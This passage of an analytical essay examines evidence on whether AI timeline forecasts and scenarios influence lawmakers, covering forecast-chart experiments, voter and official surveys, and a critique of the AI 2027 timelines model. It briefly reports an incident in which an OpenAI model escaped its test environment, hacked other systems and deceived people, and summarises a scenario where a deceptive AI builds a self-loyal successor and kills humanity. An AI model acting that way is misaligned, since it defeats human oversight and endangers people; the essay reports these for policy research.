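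The researchers also varied how they displayed the forecast. All three charts had a box covering the central 90 percent of the models' estimates, with a line for the average. The first chart had nothing else, the second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model. The third worked best, as policymakers who saw it were more likely to move towards the forecast in every range except the one above 4°C.

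It is unclear why the extra dots helped. Policymakers rated the three charts about equally credible (4.6 out of 7 on average) and the third only slightly more informative than the first. Perhaps they found it harder to dismiss a forecast when they could see how many separate models had produced it. The choice of chart made no significant difference for the students, so a format that shows no clear effect in a test on students could still be useful to officials.

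Only 18 percent of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100 percent, so the researchers rescaled the rest. For example, answers of 40, 50, 40 and 20 percent, which add up to 150, would become about 27, 33, 27 and 13. The main findings held when the researchers used the raw answers, and the students made the same mistake about as often. Still, if people who negotiate over climate forecasts seldom give consistent probabilities, a legislator who says there is a 20 percent chance of an AI disaster may not mean that number precisely.

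An AI briefing could copy the third chart by plotting every available forecast alongside the overall range. But the climate models all projected the same quantity. A chart that put the survey by Grace and colleagues next to Kokotajlo's estimate would combine forecasts based on different definitions of advanced AI.

### Earlier dates and voters' worries

Forecasters can also try to reach lawmakers through voters. This works only if a forecast makes voters more worried and the worry makes them want a policy. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested both steps in a survey of 2,440 US adults in March 2024.

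Menon and Zhang randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs, and that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace people in a wide range of work, from software engineering to nursing. These forecasts differed only in the year given, which was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and gave their opinions on several policies.

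This is close to the experiment that construal level theory calls for, in which only the date changes. The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about losing jobs or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. If nearer dates moved people to act, the group that read about 2026 should have been the most worried and the most supportive of new policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group that had not read one, but no more support for the policies.

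The distant date may even have caused the most worry. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the 2060 forecast was the only one that significantly raised worry about job loss, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible. This doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the other forecasts did, because one group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly fails to, even when the two groups hardly differ from each other. The same article says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract.

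If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly, two such groups will often differ by several percentage points by chance, and the usual margin of error for that difference is between five and six points either way. If a forecast had raised support for retraining by three points, the experiment would probably have missed it. Menon and Zhang can therefore rule out a large shift in opinion more confidently than a small one, though a large shift is what campaigners are counting on if they expect a date like 2026 to shock the public into action.

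Zhang had found much the same before chatbots arrived. *No rage against machines* (Berkman Klein Center, 2019) reports three experiments in which making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. One likely reason is that people judge these policies on other grounds. Americans were arguing about welfare and retraining long before anyone forecast AGI, and a voter can believe that AI will take her job in two years and still think that a basic income would waste money. In the previous section's calculation, she accepts the probability of the harm but doubts that the policy would avoid much of it.

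Two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to AI safety. The forecasts were about jobs, and people might react differently to a forecast of human extinction, or to a proposal they had never heard of, such as licensing the largest AI models. AI has also improved a great deal since the survey took place in March 2024, and a date two years away might sound more believable to someone who now uses AI at work. Menon and Zhang note that they did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so their explanation for the effect of the 2060 date is a guess.

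### Company chiefs and a real incident

If credibility was the problem, warnings from the heads of AI companies might help, because these executives are better known, understand the technology and would seem to have little reason to exaggerate its dangers. Engagious, an opinion research firm, tested their warnings on focus groups on 28 and 29 July 2026. It held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, and used dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

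The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In a second round on 13 and 20 August, the firm tested a revised script that replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizeable effect and that people no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

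The focus groups were small and Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, so the August participants may just have been more receptive. The firm also replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, which went over better, and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which could have disarmed sceptics on its own. Because the incident replaced the chiefs, the effect of adding a real event can't be separated from the effect of removing three people whom conservatives may have distrusted. A proper test would randomly assign people to four scripts, covering each combination of including or omitting the incident and the chiefs.

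Engagious was also looking for a message in favour of safety rules that would persuade everybody, and its summary presents the findings that way. It tested an opposing script about the benefits of AI, and reports that participants disbelieved many of the promises about health, food and the economy. But the firm wrote both scripts, and supporters of rapid development might have made a better case.

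Even so, the result is what one would expect from Kingdon's theory that a problem gets attention once an event makes it visible. People have to trust the forecaster to believe a forecast, whereas an incident has already happened. The two can work together, because an escape from a test environment is far from a catastrophe, and listeners need some account of how AI might develop before they can see the escape as a warning of catastrophe. The August script gave that account by describing present problems first, then the incident, then future dangers.

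In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to the idea of "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States adopted, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. If voters already support a measure, a campaigner may gain little by first trying to convince them of a forecast.

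Politicians may also judge sources differently from voters. Senator Hawley, a conservative Republican, quickly cited the three Anthropic researchers' extinction warning in his letter to OpenAI. He may have found researchers more believable than chief executives, or just found their words useful for an investigation he already wanted. We can't tell which from a focus group of voters.

### After a forecast misses

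All the studies so far recorded people's first reaction to a forecast. A lawmaker who follows AI for several years will see forecasts fail or change, as many people did when Kokotajlo's median date moved back. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in economics, where central banks publish inflation forecasts that are regularly wrong. *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026), a Bank of England working paper, compared two ways of presenting these forecasts. A *point forecast* is a single line. A *fan chart* adds shaded bands around the line to show the range in which inflation will probably fall, and the bands widen further into the future.

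They first tested whether people understand these and four other formats, using 300 members of the public and 75 experts. Most people could find the most likely value in any of them. The public rated the single line the easiest to read, but half of them thought it showed that there was little uncertainty, when it gives no information about uncertainty. Participants were also asked how likely inflation was to fall within a certain range. About half of those who saw a fan chart answered correctly, but almost nobody who saw a single line gave the right answer, which was that the chart did not show it.

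For the main experiment, the researchers invented an economy and paid members of the public for accurate predictions. The abstract gives the number of participants as 1,600, but the tables have 1,598 observations and each person did the task twice, so the real number may be nearer 800. Participants saw 12 years of inflation figures and the bank's past forecasts, and predicted inflation for the next three years. They then saw the bank's forecast for those years, as either a line or a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. Next they learned the actual figure for the first year, which differed from the bank's forecast by an amount the researchers varied at random. Finally, they saw an updated forecast from the bank.

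The researchers measured how close people's predictions were to the bank's, which they call anchoring. This shows reliance more directly than trust, which they never asked about. Before people saw the bank's forecast, 65 percent of their predictions for the third year were within half a percentage point of it. Afterwards, 90 percent were. When the forecast for the first year turned out to be wrong, the share fell back to 65 percent. The updated forecast raised it to 84 percent.

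At first, people who saw the fan chart strayed about 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw the single line. After a miss, the result depended on the kind of error. McMahon and colleagues call an error unlucky if it moved inflation away from the level the bank had forecast for the third year, and lucky if it moved inflation towards it. After unlucky errors, fan-chart viewers stayed about 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than those who had seen the line. After large unlucky errors in which inflation came out too high, they stayed about 0.25 points closer.

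McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy because its benefit after large unlucky errors is several times its initial disadvantage. They advise central banks not to abandon it lightly. Averaged over all errors, lucky and unlucky, the two formats did about equally well, and the difference of 0.01 points could easily be chance. The fan chart's advantage after bad errors also faded once the bank published its update. However, people in the experiment had a financial reason to keep paying attention. Outside the experiment, someone who feels misled can stop listening before any update arrives, and McMahon and colleagues suggest that fan charts might help prevent this.

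Participants also underestimated how uncertain the future was. When asked for a range that would "almost certainly include the true value", between 65 and 75 percent chose one narrower than the range that had held the middle half of past inflation figures. Fan charts helped a little, mostly when the shading covered 90 rather than 70 percent of outcomes. A lawmaker who hears only that AGI has a median date of 2030 may well make the same mistake and imagine a range of two or three years when the forecaster means decades.

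A *dot plot*, one of the formats in the first test, has one dot for each forecaster's best guess. It shows only how much the forecasters disagree, but many people read it as if it showed the probabilities of different outcomes. If ten AI researchers all gave 2032 as their median year for AGI, their dots would sit on top of each other, even if each researcher saw a one in ten chance that AGI would not arrive before 2060. The dots that worked well on climate policymakers in Paris came with a box showing a range, which may have made them easier to interpret. But Bosetti and colleagues measured whether policymakers moved towards the forecast, which they could have done without understanding the chart correctly. A chart for lawmakers should probably include both the individual estimates and a range that reflects each forecaster's own doubts.

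Inflation forecasts are easier to judge than AGI forecasts because a new inflation figure arrives regularly and soon shows everyone how far off the forecast was. AGI either has or has not arrived, and forecasters usually revise their date before it passes, so critics can complain that the forecasters changed their minds but can't point to a measured error. The invented bank's forecasts were also as good as any could be, because the researchers calculated them from the same equations that produced the inflation figures. Participants were therefore right to stay close to the bank's forecasts after a miss. Nobody has shown that AI forecasters deserve the same trust, and if a wide range protects the reputation of a good forecaster, it could also protect that of a bad one.

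### What nobody has tested

The table shows how far each study was from the case of a lawmaker who reads an AI scenario and then has to vote.

| Study | Who responded | Prediction they saw | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | US state legislative offices | None | Clicks, webinar registration and attendance |
| Hatz and colleagues | Local US officials | None | Opinion of AI's effect up to 2100 |
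| Bosetti and colleagues | Policymakers at the Paris climate talks | Warming by 2100 | Probabilities for four ranges of warming |
| Menon and Zhang | US adults | The year AI threatens jobs | Worry about jobs and support for policies |
| Engagious | Conservative and liberal voters | Warnings of AI catastrophe | Reactions to a script |
| McMahon and colleagues | UK public | Inflation in an invented economy | Distance from the bank's forecast |

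Officials took part in the first three studies, but of these officials, only the climate policymakers saw a forecast. Only voters saw predictions about AI. Applying these results to Congress requires assuming that legislators respond as voters do, or that they treat AI forecasts as negotiators treat climate models. Bosetti and colleagues found differences between policymakers and students, which is a reason to doubt the first assumption. The second is more plausible, though climate science had a much longer record by 2015 than AI forecasting has now. No study gave anyone a full scenario like *AI 2027*, and none recorded a vote.

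Still, the studies agree that it is easier to get people's attention or raise their concern than to change what they want the government to do. Menon and Zhang found this within a single experiment. Conversely, members of the Engagious groups supported safety rules without sharing the fears that the rules address. If an advocate reports that a scenario has had a million readers, or that a senator's staff asked for a copy, that shows only that the scenario got attention.

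Researchers could run a better test, because the political scientist Adam Zelizer has already done something similar with ordinary legislation. While working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he met about 75 legislators to brief them on real bills. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator, as he explained in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He could then compare legislators' positions on bills he had explained to them with their positions on bills he had not.

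In an AI version, researchers could give some legislators a scenario, give others a one-page forecast with the same dates and probabilities, and give the rest nothing. They would then record each legislator's vote on a particular AI bill. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the story influences votes beyond the effect of the forecast alone, as Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests it would.

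A similar experiment with AI scenarios would have trouble getting a large enough sample. Zelizer got 16 observations from each legislator because a briefing on one bill should not much affect opinions of the others. A scenario about superintelligence could change a legislator's opinion of every AI bill at once, so researchers would have to compare different legislators with each other. With 75 in each group and a closely divided vote, chance alone could produce a gap of about 16 percentage points, so only a very persuasive scenario would have a detectable effect. Researchers could recruit from several states, but then the bills would differ. Legislators also learn from one another, a subject covered in *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018). A member who found the scenario alarming would probably mention it to colleagues, including some in the control group.

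## Surveys of what officials believe about advanced AI

A forecast of AGI by 2032 is new to legislators who have never thought about the subject, but not to those who already expect AGI by then. Surveys could show how many legislators are in each group, but they often don't distinguish between having heard of a forecast, believing it, and giving it priority over other business.

In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked the British government when it thought superintelligence would arrive. Lord Leong, answering for the government, told the House of Lords that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He did not adopt the forecast himself.

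Officials' beliefs about AI also don't determine how much priority they give it. A senator who expects AGI in 2032 may still spend her week on a budget that runs out on Friday. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, has argued that Congress should not ignore the risk of AI ending humanity even if the chance is one in a thousand. He could therefore put AI near the top of his agenda while thinking that the disaster almost certainly won't happen.

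### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues, who ran the experiment with a long-term prompt, also surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, all from counties, municipalities and townships rather than state legislatures or Congress. The share who expected AI's effects up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 percent, and support for government regulation rose from 56 to 74 percent. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely change either figure by more than about six points.

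OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two waves. Officials may have become more worried because they could see what AI could do, because of the news coverage, or because of researchers' warnings that the coverage repeated. The last explanation would mean that a forecast changed their minds, rather than a product. Everyone in the second wave had lived through the same months, so the survey has no comparison group that missed ChatGPT. Officials who were already worried may also have been more willing to answer a survey about AI once AI was in the news. Still, opinion moved a long way in a period when a real product appeared, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

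Of the officials surveyed, 83 percent expected more surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69 percent more misinformation and 59 percent more political polarisation. Most (62 percent) also thought AI would be good for American innovation. An official could give all of these answers without having heard of AGI, so the 55 percent with a negative view of the long run does not measure how many take transformative AI seriously.

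The survey also found that 52 percent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Even using the lower 2022 figure for support for regulation, the two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some officials must have wanted regulation but felt too poorly informed to decide what it should be. Those officials would presumably rely heavily on whoever briefed them.

### Dates from national security professionals

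*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey, which asked participants for dates. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran it between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 to anyone who finished more than 70 questions. In all, 111 people did so, 16 of them in an interview.

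Of the 111 participants, 87 percent had worked for the US government, and about 17 percent of those (roughly 16 people) had worked in or for Congress. Nearly all participants, 93 percent, had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may overrepresent people who think AI is an important issue, and they do not present it as representative. The survey is better evidence of what AI specialists in national security think than of what a typical general or committee aide thinks.

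The survey defined "AGI-like" systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median best guess for their arrival was 2032, and 80 percent of respondents expected them by 2035. The median date for the transition from these systems to superintelligence was 2038, although 20 respondents said it would never happen.

These dates are much earlier than 2047, the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines doing every task, though the definitions differ and the surveys were three years apart. They are close to the dates given by professional forecasters. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret the overlap as a sign that the coming change is large enough for different groups to notice it independently. A simpler explanation is that the respondents had read the forecasts. Eighty-five percent of them work on analysing AI's risks and opportunities or developing strategies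 for dealing with them, so they could hardly have missed the published dates. If they took their dates from the forecasters, their agreement is not additional evidence that the forecasters are right. Asking respondents where their dates came from would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Some respondents had heard the forecasts and rejected the whole approach. "I don't think AGI/ASI [artificial superintelligence] are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote. Others accused companies of manipulating the definitions to attract investment.

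The survey also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Respondents probably had different events in mind, because the phrase could describe an AI agent that briefly escapes from a test or one that nobody can ever shut down. In the weaker sense, it happened within days of the survey's close, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

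Respondents thought mass death was less likely. Only 26 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent. Many who saw a serious chance of losing control of AI therefore can't have expected it to end in disaster.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Mariami Tkeshelashvili, speaking at the launch event, described respondents as "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But their median estimate was 33 percent, so at least half of them thought it would probably not happen.

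### How much risk they would accept

The institute asked how high a risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Thirty-five percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, while 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who set it at 20 percent or higher. Another 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit.

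Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then compared the level of risk each person found acceptable with the same person's estimate of the risk. Fifty-six people, about half of the sample, gave definite answers to both questions. Of these, 61 percent put the risk at or above their acceptable limit (45 percent in a higher range and 16 percent in the same range), and 39 percent put it in a lower range.

The middle group's answers are ambiguous, because someone who estimates the risk at 2 percent and would accept 4 percent would choose the range from 1 to 5 percent both times, even though the risk is within her limit. Only the 45 percent, or about 25 of the 111 who took part, definitely thought the risk too high. Yet in the foreword Jack Shanahan, a retired general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, write that a "majority of respondents" put the risk at or above their own threshold.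 A lawmaker who read only the foreword could easily conclude that most of the national security establishment thinks AI development has become unacceptably dangerous.

The Future of Life Institute was a partner in the work and paid for part of it. The institute organised the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. The report's acknowledgements include the institute's head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, who also recommended policies at the launch. None of this shows that the funding changed the answers. Two of the authors came from the Forecasting Research Institute, and the report describes its methods and limitations in detail. But the people most willing to spend 30 to 50 minutes answering questions about AI risk may well be those most worried about it. Drawing names at random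 from government staff lists and following up with those who did not reply would do more to address that concern than changing the funder.

### What members of Congress have said in public

Members of Congress seldom answer surveys of this kind, so one independent analyst spent about $300 on AI models to try to infer their beliefs from their public statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously the member took AGI, how concerned they were about human extinction, and how much they focused on competition with China. On the China scale, 0 meant the member did not treat the competition as relevant, 50 meant it was one consideration among several, and 100 meant it was the only one.

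About 20 members of Congress, or roughly 4 percent, appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from another 151 members, or 28 percent. The study predates September 2026, so it does not cover the hearings, letters and bills of that autumn.

The analyst's list of members of Congress interested in AGI has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans, and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The analyst found that five of the Republicans were concerned only about losing a race to China, while most of the Democrats also discussed dangers from the technology itself. A forecaster who persuades a member of Congress that AGI is coming may therefore gain a vote for faster development instead of safety rules.

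Both the 4 percent and the names on the list are uncertain. Representative Eric Burlison is listed with a quote that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technological changes, but many people who dismiss AGI would agree with that. The evidence for Representative Dan Crenshaw is a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Stricter scoring might have removed both. The analyst checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but called the scores noisy. Two people could score a random sample of members without seeing the model's scores, to measure how often all three agree.

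The silent members are a bigger problem. Some may have no opinion, some may keep theirs private, and the search may have missed what others said. If a third of the 151 silent members privately took AGI seriously, the total would be about 70 instead of 20. The count of 20 could also be too high, because a politician can warn about superintelligence to attract attention without expecting it to arrive.

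Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training, so they can judge some of the evidence themselves. Bill Foster, a physicist, programmed neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Beyer enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. Three people are too few to show that training makes legislators worry, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already interested in AI.

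### Asking a chatbot

Policymakers increasingly get information from AI, including information about AI itself. Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on Washington politics, surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in 2026. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers*, 27 percent said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025 and about the same share as for experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least daily, most often for background research on policies and issues. Daily use was higher among Republicans (69 percent) than Democrats (57 percent).

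The survey ran from 3 February to 20 April. Penta Group's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026) adds that the sample included "key opinion formers", so some of the 2,060 respondents may not have been policymakers or their staff. Penta also has a commercial reason to publicise a striking trend. The phrase "informs their perspective" is broad, and could cover uses as different as a chatbot changing a senator's vote and explaining an abbreviation to an aide.

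Some congressional staff check chatbot output very little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna had pasted a chatbot's reply, including its timestamp, into the public record of the annual defence bill. When people noticed, Luna wrote that "most staff use it."

An aide who asks a chatbot when AGI will arrive may get a useful summary of several forecasts, which most offices do not have time to compile. But a chatbot that does not search the web can only draw on its training data, so it might give Kokotajlo's old median estimate after he had changed it. The company that built the chatbot may also have a stake in the bill the aide is researching. Some of the national security professionals already worried about this kind of dependence on the industry, and one described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype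 from technical reality."

### Legislators outside the United States

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked legislators in another country whether or when they expect AGI. The closest British survey is from 2023, when the polling company YouGov questioned over 100 members of Parliament for Appraise, a network of AI policy professionals. In Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), 44 percent were optimistic about AI, but only 23 percent felt they understood what it would mean for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do* reports that 27 percent were more pessimistic than optimistic and 29 percent were unsure. The uses Carter describes, such as spam filters and credit scores, were already familiar.

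Parliaments have also surveyed themselves about AI for other purposes. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Zambia's National Assembly asked all its members and staff what they knew about AI so that it could plan their training, and found that their knowledge was uneven. The *45th Bi-annual Report* (2026) of COSAC, a body through which national parliaments in the European Union cooperate, draws on a questionnaire those parliaments answered about their use of AI tools. Using AI for tasks such as transcribing debates doesn't show whether a parliament has a view on superintelligence.

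Signatures collected by British campaigners offer indirect evidence of what lawmakers believe. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reports that over 100 parliamentarians backed a campaign by ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence, for stricter rules. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill to ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They make up about 5 percent of the two houses.

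This figure does not reliably measure the share of British legislators who believe the forecasts, because one member might sign as a favour to a colleague, while another might expect superintelligence by 2030 but not sign because they think a ban unworkable. The government's position also shows that taking a prediction seriously does not always lead to acting on it. In January 2026 a minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When the 70 legislators wrote in September, the government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

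### Where AI ranks

Penta's survey comes closest to measuring how high a priority AI is. When asked which areas most needed more federal regulation, 51 percent of respondents put AI in their top three. Cryptocurrency came second with 34 percent, and healthcare costs third with 27 percent.

This shows that AI is prominent among subjects for regulation, but the list did not include wars, taxes or immigration, which compete with AI for a legislator's time. Respondents could also have been thinking of fake videos, children's safety or electricity bills rather than AGI. Similarly, the national security survey asked respondents to rank threats from AI against one another, but not against other threats such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In that ranking, 72 percent put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 percent for people gradually giving up control to AI.

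Congress makes that kind of choice every week. In 2026, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power with company executives and academics. Members elsewhere in the building were debating the war with Iran, government surveillance powers and funding for the Department of Homeland Security, according to an article posted by Representative Dave Min's office. Even at the roundtable, Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy demand and its use in the Iran war.

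A short questionnaire could separately measure legislators' exposure to AGI forecasts, their own beliefs about AGI, and the priority they give to AI legislation. Researchers would ask each legislator which forecasts she had seen, what probability she gave to AGI by 2030 and by 2040, and which bills due for a vote next month she would postpone to make room for one on AI.

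## How the AI 2027 forecast was built and what its critics found

*AI 2027* is the best-known AI scenario, and outsiders can check it more thoroughly than most because it came with five research supplements and the code for its simulations. Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, though presumably few of them read the code. Those who did found out how much of the forecast came from data and how much from the forecasters' judgement.

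### The story and its supplements

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. Its AI agents are clumsy assistants in 2025. In early 2027 they take over its programming, and by the end of the year they have taken over its research and produced a superintelligence. China steals one of the models, and the race makes both countries reluctant to slow down. Then OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.

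In the "race" ending, the company keeps using the system, which designs a successor loyal to itself. AI kills humanity a few years later. In the "slowdown" ending, the company shuts the system down and builds a superintelligence that obeys people, but a small committee of executives and officials ends up with enormous power.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they were not aiming for any particular ending. They finished the race ending first, then wrote a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. They called the forecasting task "impossible" and compared it to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which can help officers prepare even if a real war would go differently.

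The supplements cover computing power, security, the goals AI systems might have, the date when AI takes over coding, and the speed of progress after that. The year in the title depends most on the coding date. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) tries to estimate that date by forecasting when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies per human research engineer on 5 percent of its computing budget. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

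### Extending the trend in task length

The simpler of their two methods extends METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. The program picks a value for each input from a range, calculates a date, and repeats this many times to get a spread of dates. The table gives Lifland's middle values.

| Input | Lifland's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80 percent success | 15 minutes | METR's measurement |
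| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | Judgement, after comparing several measured trends |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years | Judgement |
| Shape of the trend | 45 percent steady, 45 percent speeding up, 10 percent slowing down | Judgement |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | Judgement, informed by past price falls |
| Companies' lead with unreleased models | 1.2 months | Judgement |
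| Speed of AI research with AI's help | 1.1 times the unaided speed, rising to 8.5 | Judgement |

Only the 15-minute figure came directly from a measurement. METR's data also informed the doubling time, but the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to decide how much weight to give the few recent data points.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half of work. Lifland chose ten years, about 80 times as long, to allow for the differences between METR's test tasks and real jobs. Yet with this method both got a median date of 2027, mainly because of the assumed shape of the trend.

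### How the curve can decide the date

Suppose an AI can complete one-hour tasks, and a forecaster wants to know when it will complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The length of the tasks it can complete has to double about 7.4 times, because 2 to the power of 7.4 is roughly 167. If each doubling takes seven months, that will take about 52 months.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The first takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third about 5.7, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

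7 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.9) months.

For 7.4 doublings, the total is about 38 months. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 70 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon after 70 months, whereas the steady trend never does.

| Horizon to reach | Doublings | Steady trend | Each doubling 10 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | 52 months | 38 months |
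| A working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 77 months | 48 months |
| 100 working years | 17.6 | 123 months | 59 months |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 70 months |

Early on, it's hard to tell which of the two curves an AI is following. After two doublings they are only about three weeks apart, which is less than the error in most measurements of this kind, but their dates for a 100-year horizon differ by more than five years. The forecast is also sensitive to the 10 percent figure. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, the curve would reach infinity after 140 months instead of 70.

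The accelerating curve explains how Lifland and Jurkovic could disagree about the threshold but agree about the date. Starting from a time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a steady trend reaches Jurkovic's threshold after about 45 months and Lifland's after about 73. The accelerating curve reaches them after about 29 and 37 months, so Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher but is reached only eight months later.

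### From a benchmark to a real job

The second method, which the authors preferred, starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also developed. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best human score on five of its seven tasks. They then listed the "gaps" between doing well on RE-Bench and doing the job of an engineer at an AI company, and estimated how long AI would take to cross each one at the 2024 rate of progress.

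Lifland allowed 18 months for AI to become capable of month-long tasks, 3 to handle large codebases, and 6 to work without ready-made tests. He added 1.4 months for running several linked projects, 1.7 for learning the company's specialised work, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything he had not thought of. These add up to 42.5 months.

Jurkovic's middle estimates for the gaps add up to about 33 months, while those from forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to about 75. These totals are rough, because adding the middle values of lopsided ranges usually gives too low a figure. The FutureSearch forecasters allowed 18 months just for managing without ready-made tests, while Jurkovic allowed 3. Lifland and Jurkovic had trend data for task length and for cost and speed, but they acknowledged that they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously.

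### When AI speeds up AI research

Both methods then bring the date forward to account for AI helping to develop better AI. The program advances one day at a time. At the start, AI makes research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI. Each day's progress raises this multiplier a little, so the next day's progress is slightly larger. By the time the superhuman coder arrives, Lifland's multiplier is 8.5.

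Without this step, Lifland's median under the original version of the second method would have been four years later. Nobody in 2025 could measure what the multiplier would be in 2027.

With everything included, the second method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. Each forecaster then adjusted for factors outside the model, such as geopolitics, the economy and possible mistakes. Their final medians for the superhuman coder were all later than 2027: 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The 80 percent ranges for Lifland and FutureSearch ran past 2050.

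### A physicist reads the code

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. For *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) went through roughly 300 lines of code and redrew the curves. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and his group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Lifland and colleagues (2025) published their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that December.

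titotal's main target was the accelerating curve. On the original settings it reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), whatever the starting horizon. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland and colleagues answered that the test changed only one of two linked numbers. If doublings get easier as AI handles longer tasks, an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds should also have a much longer doubling time. That is a good answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should take 10 percent less time and not 5.

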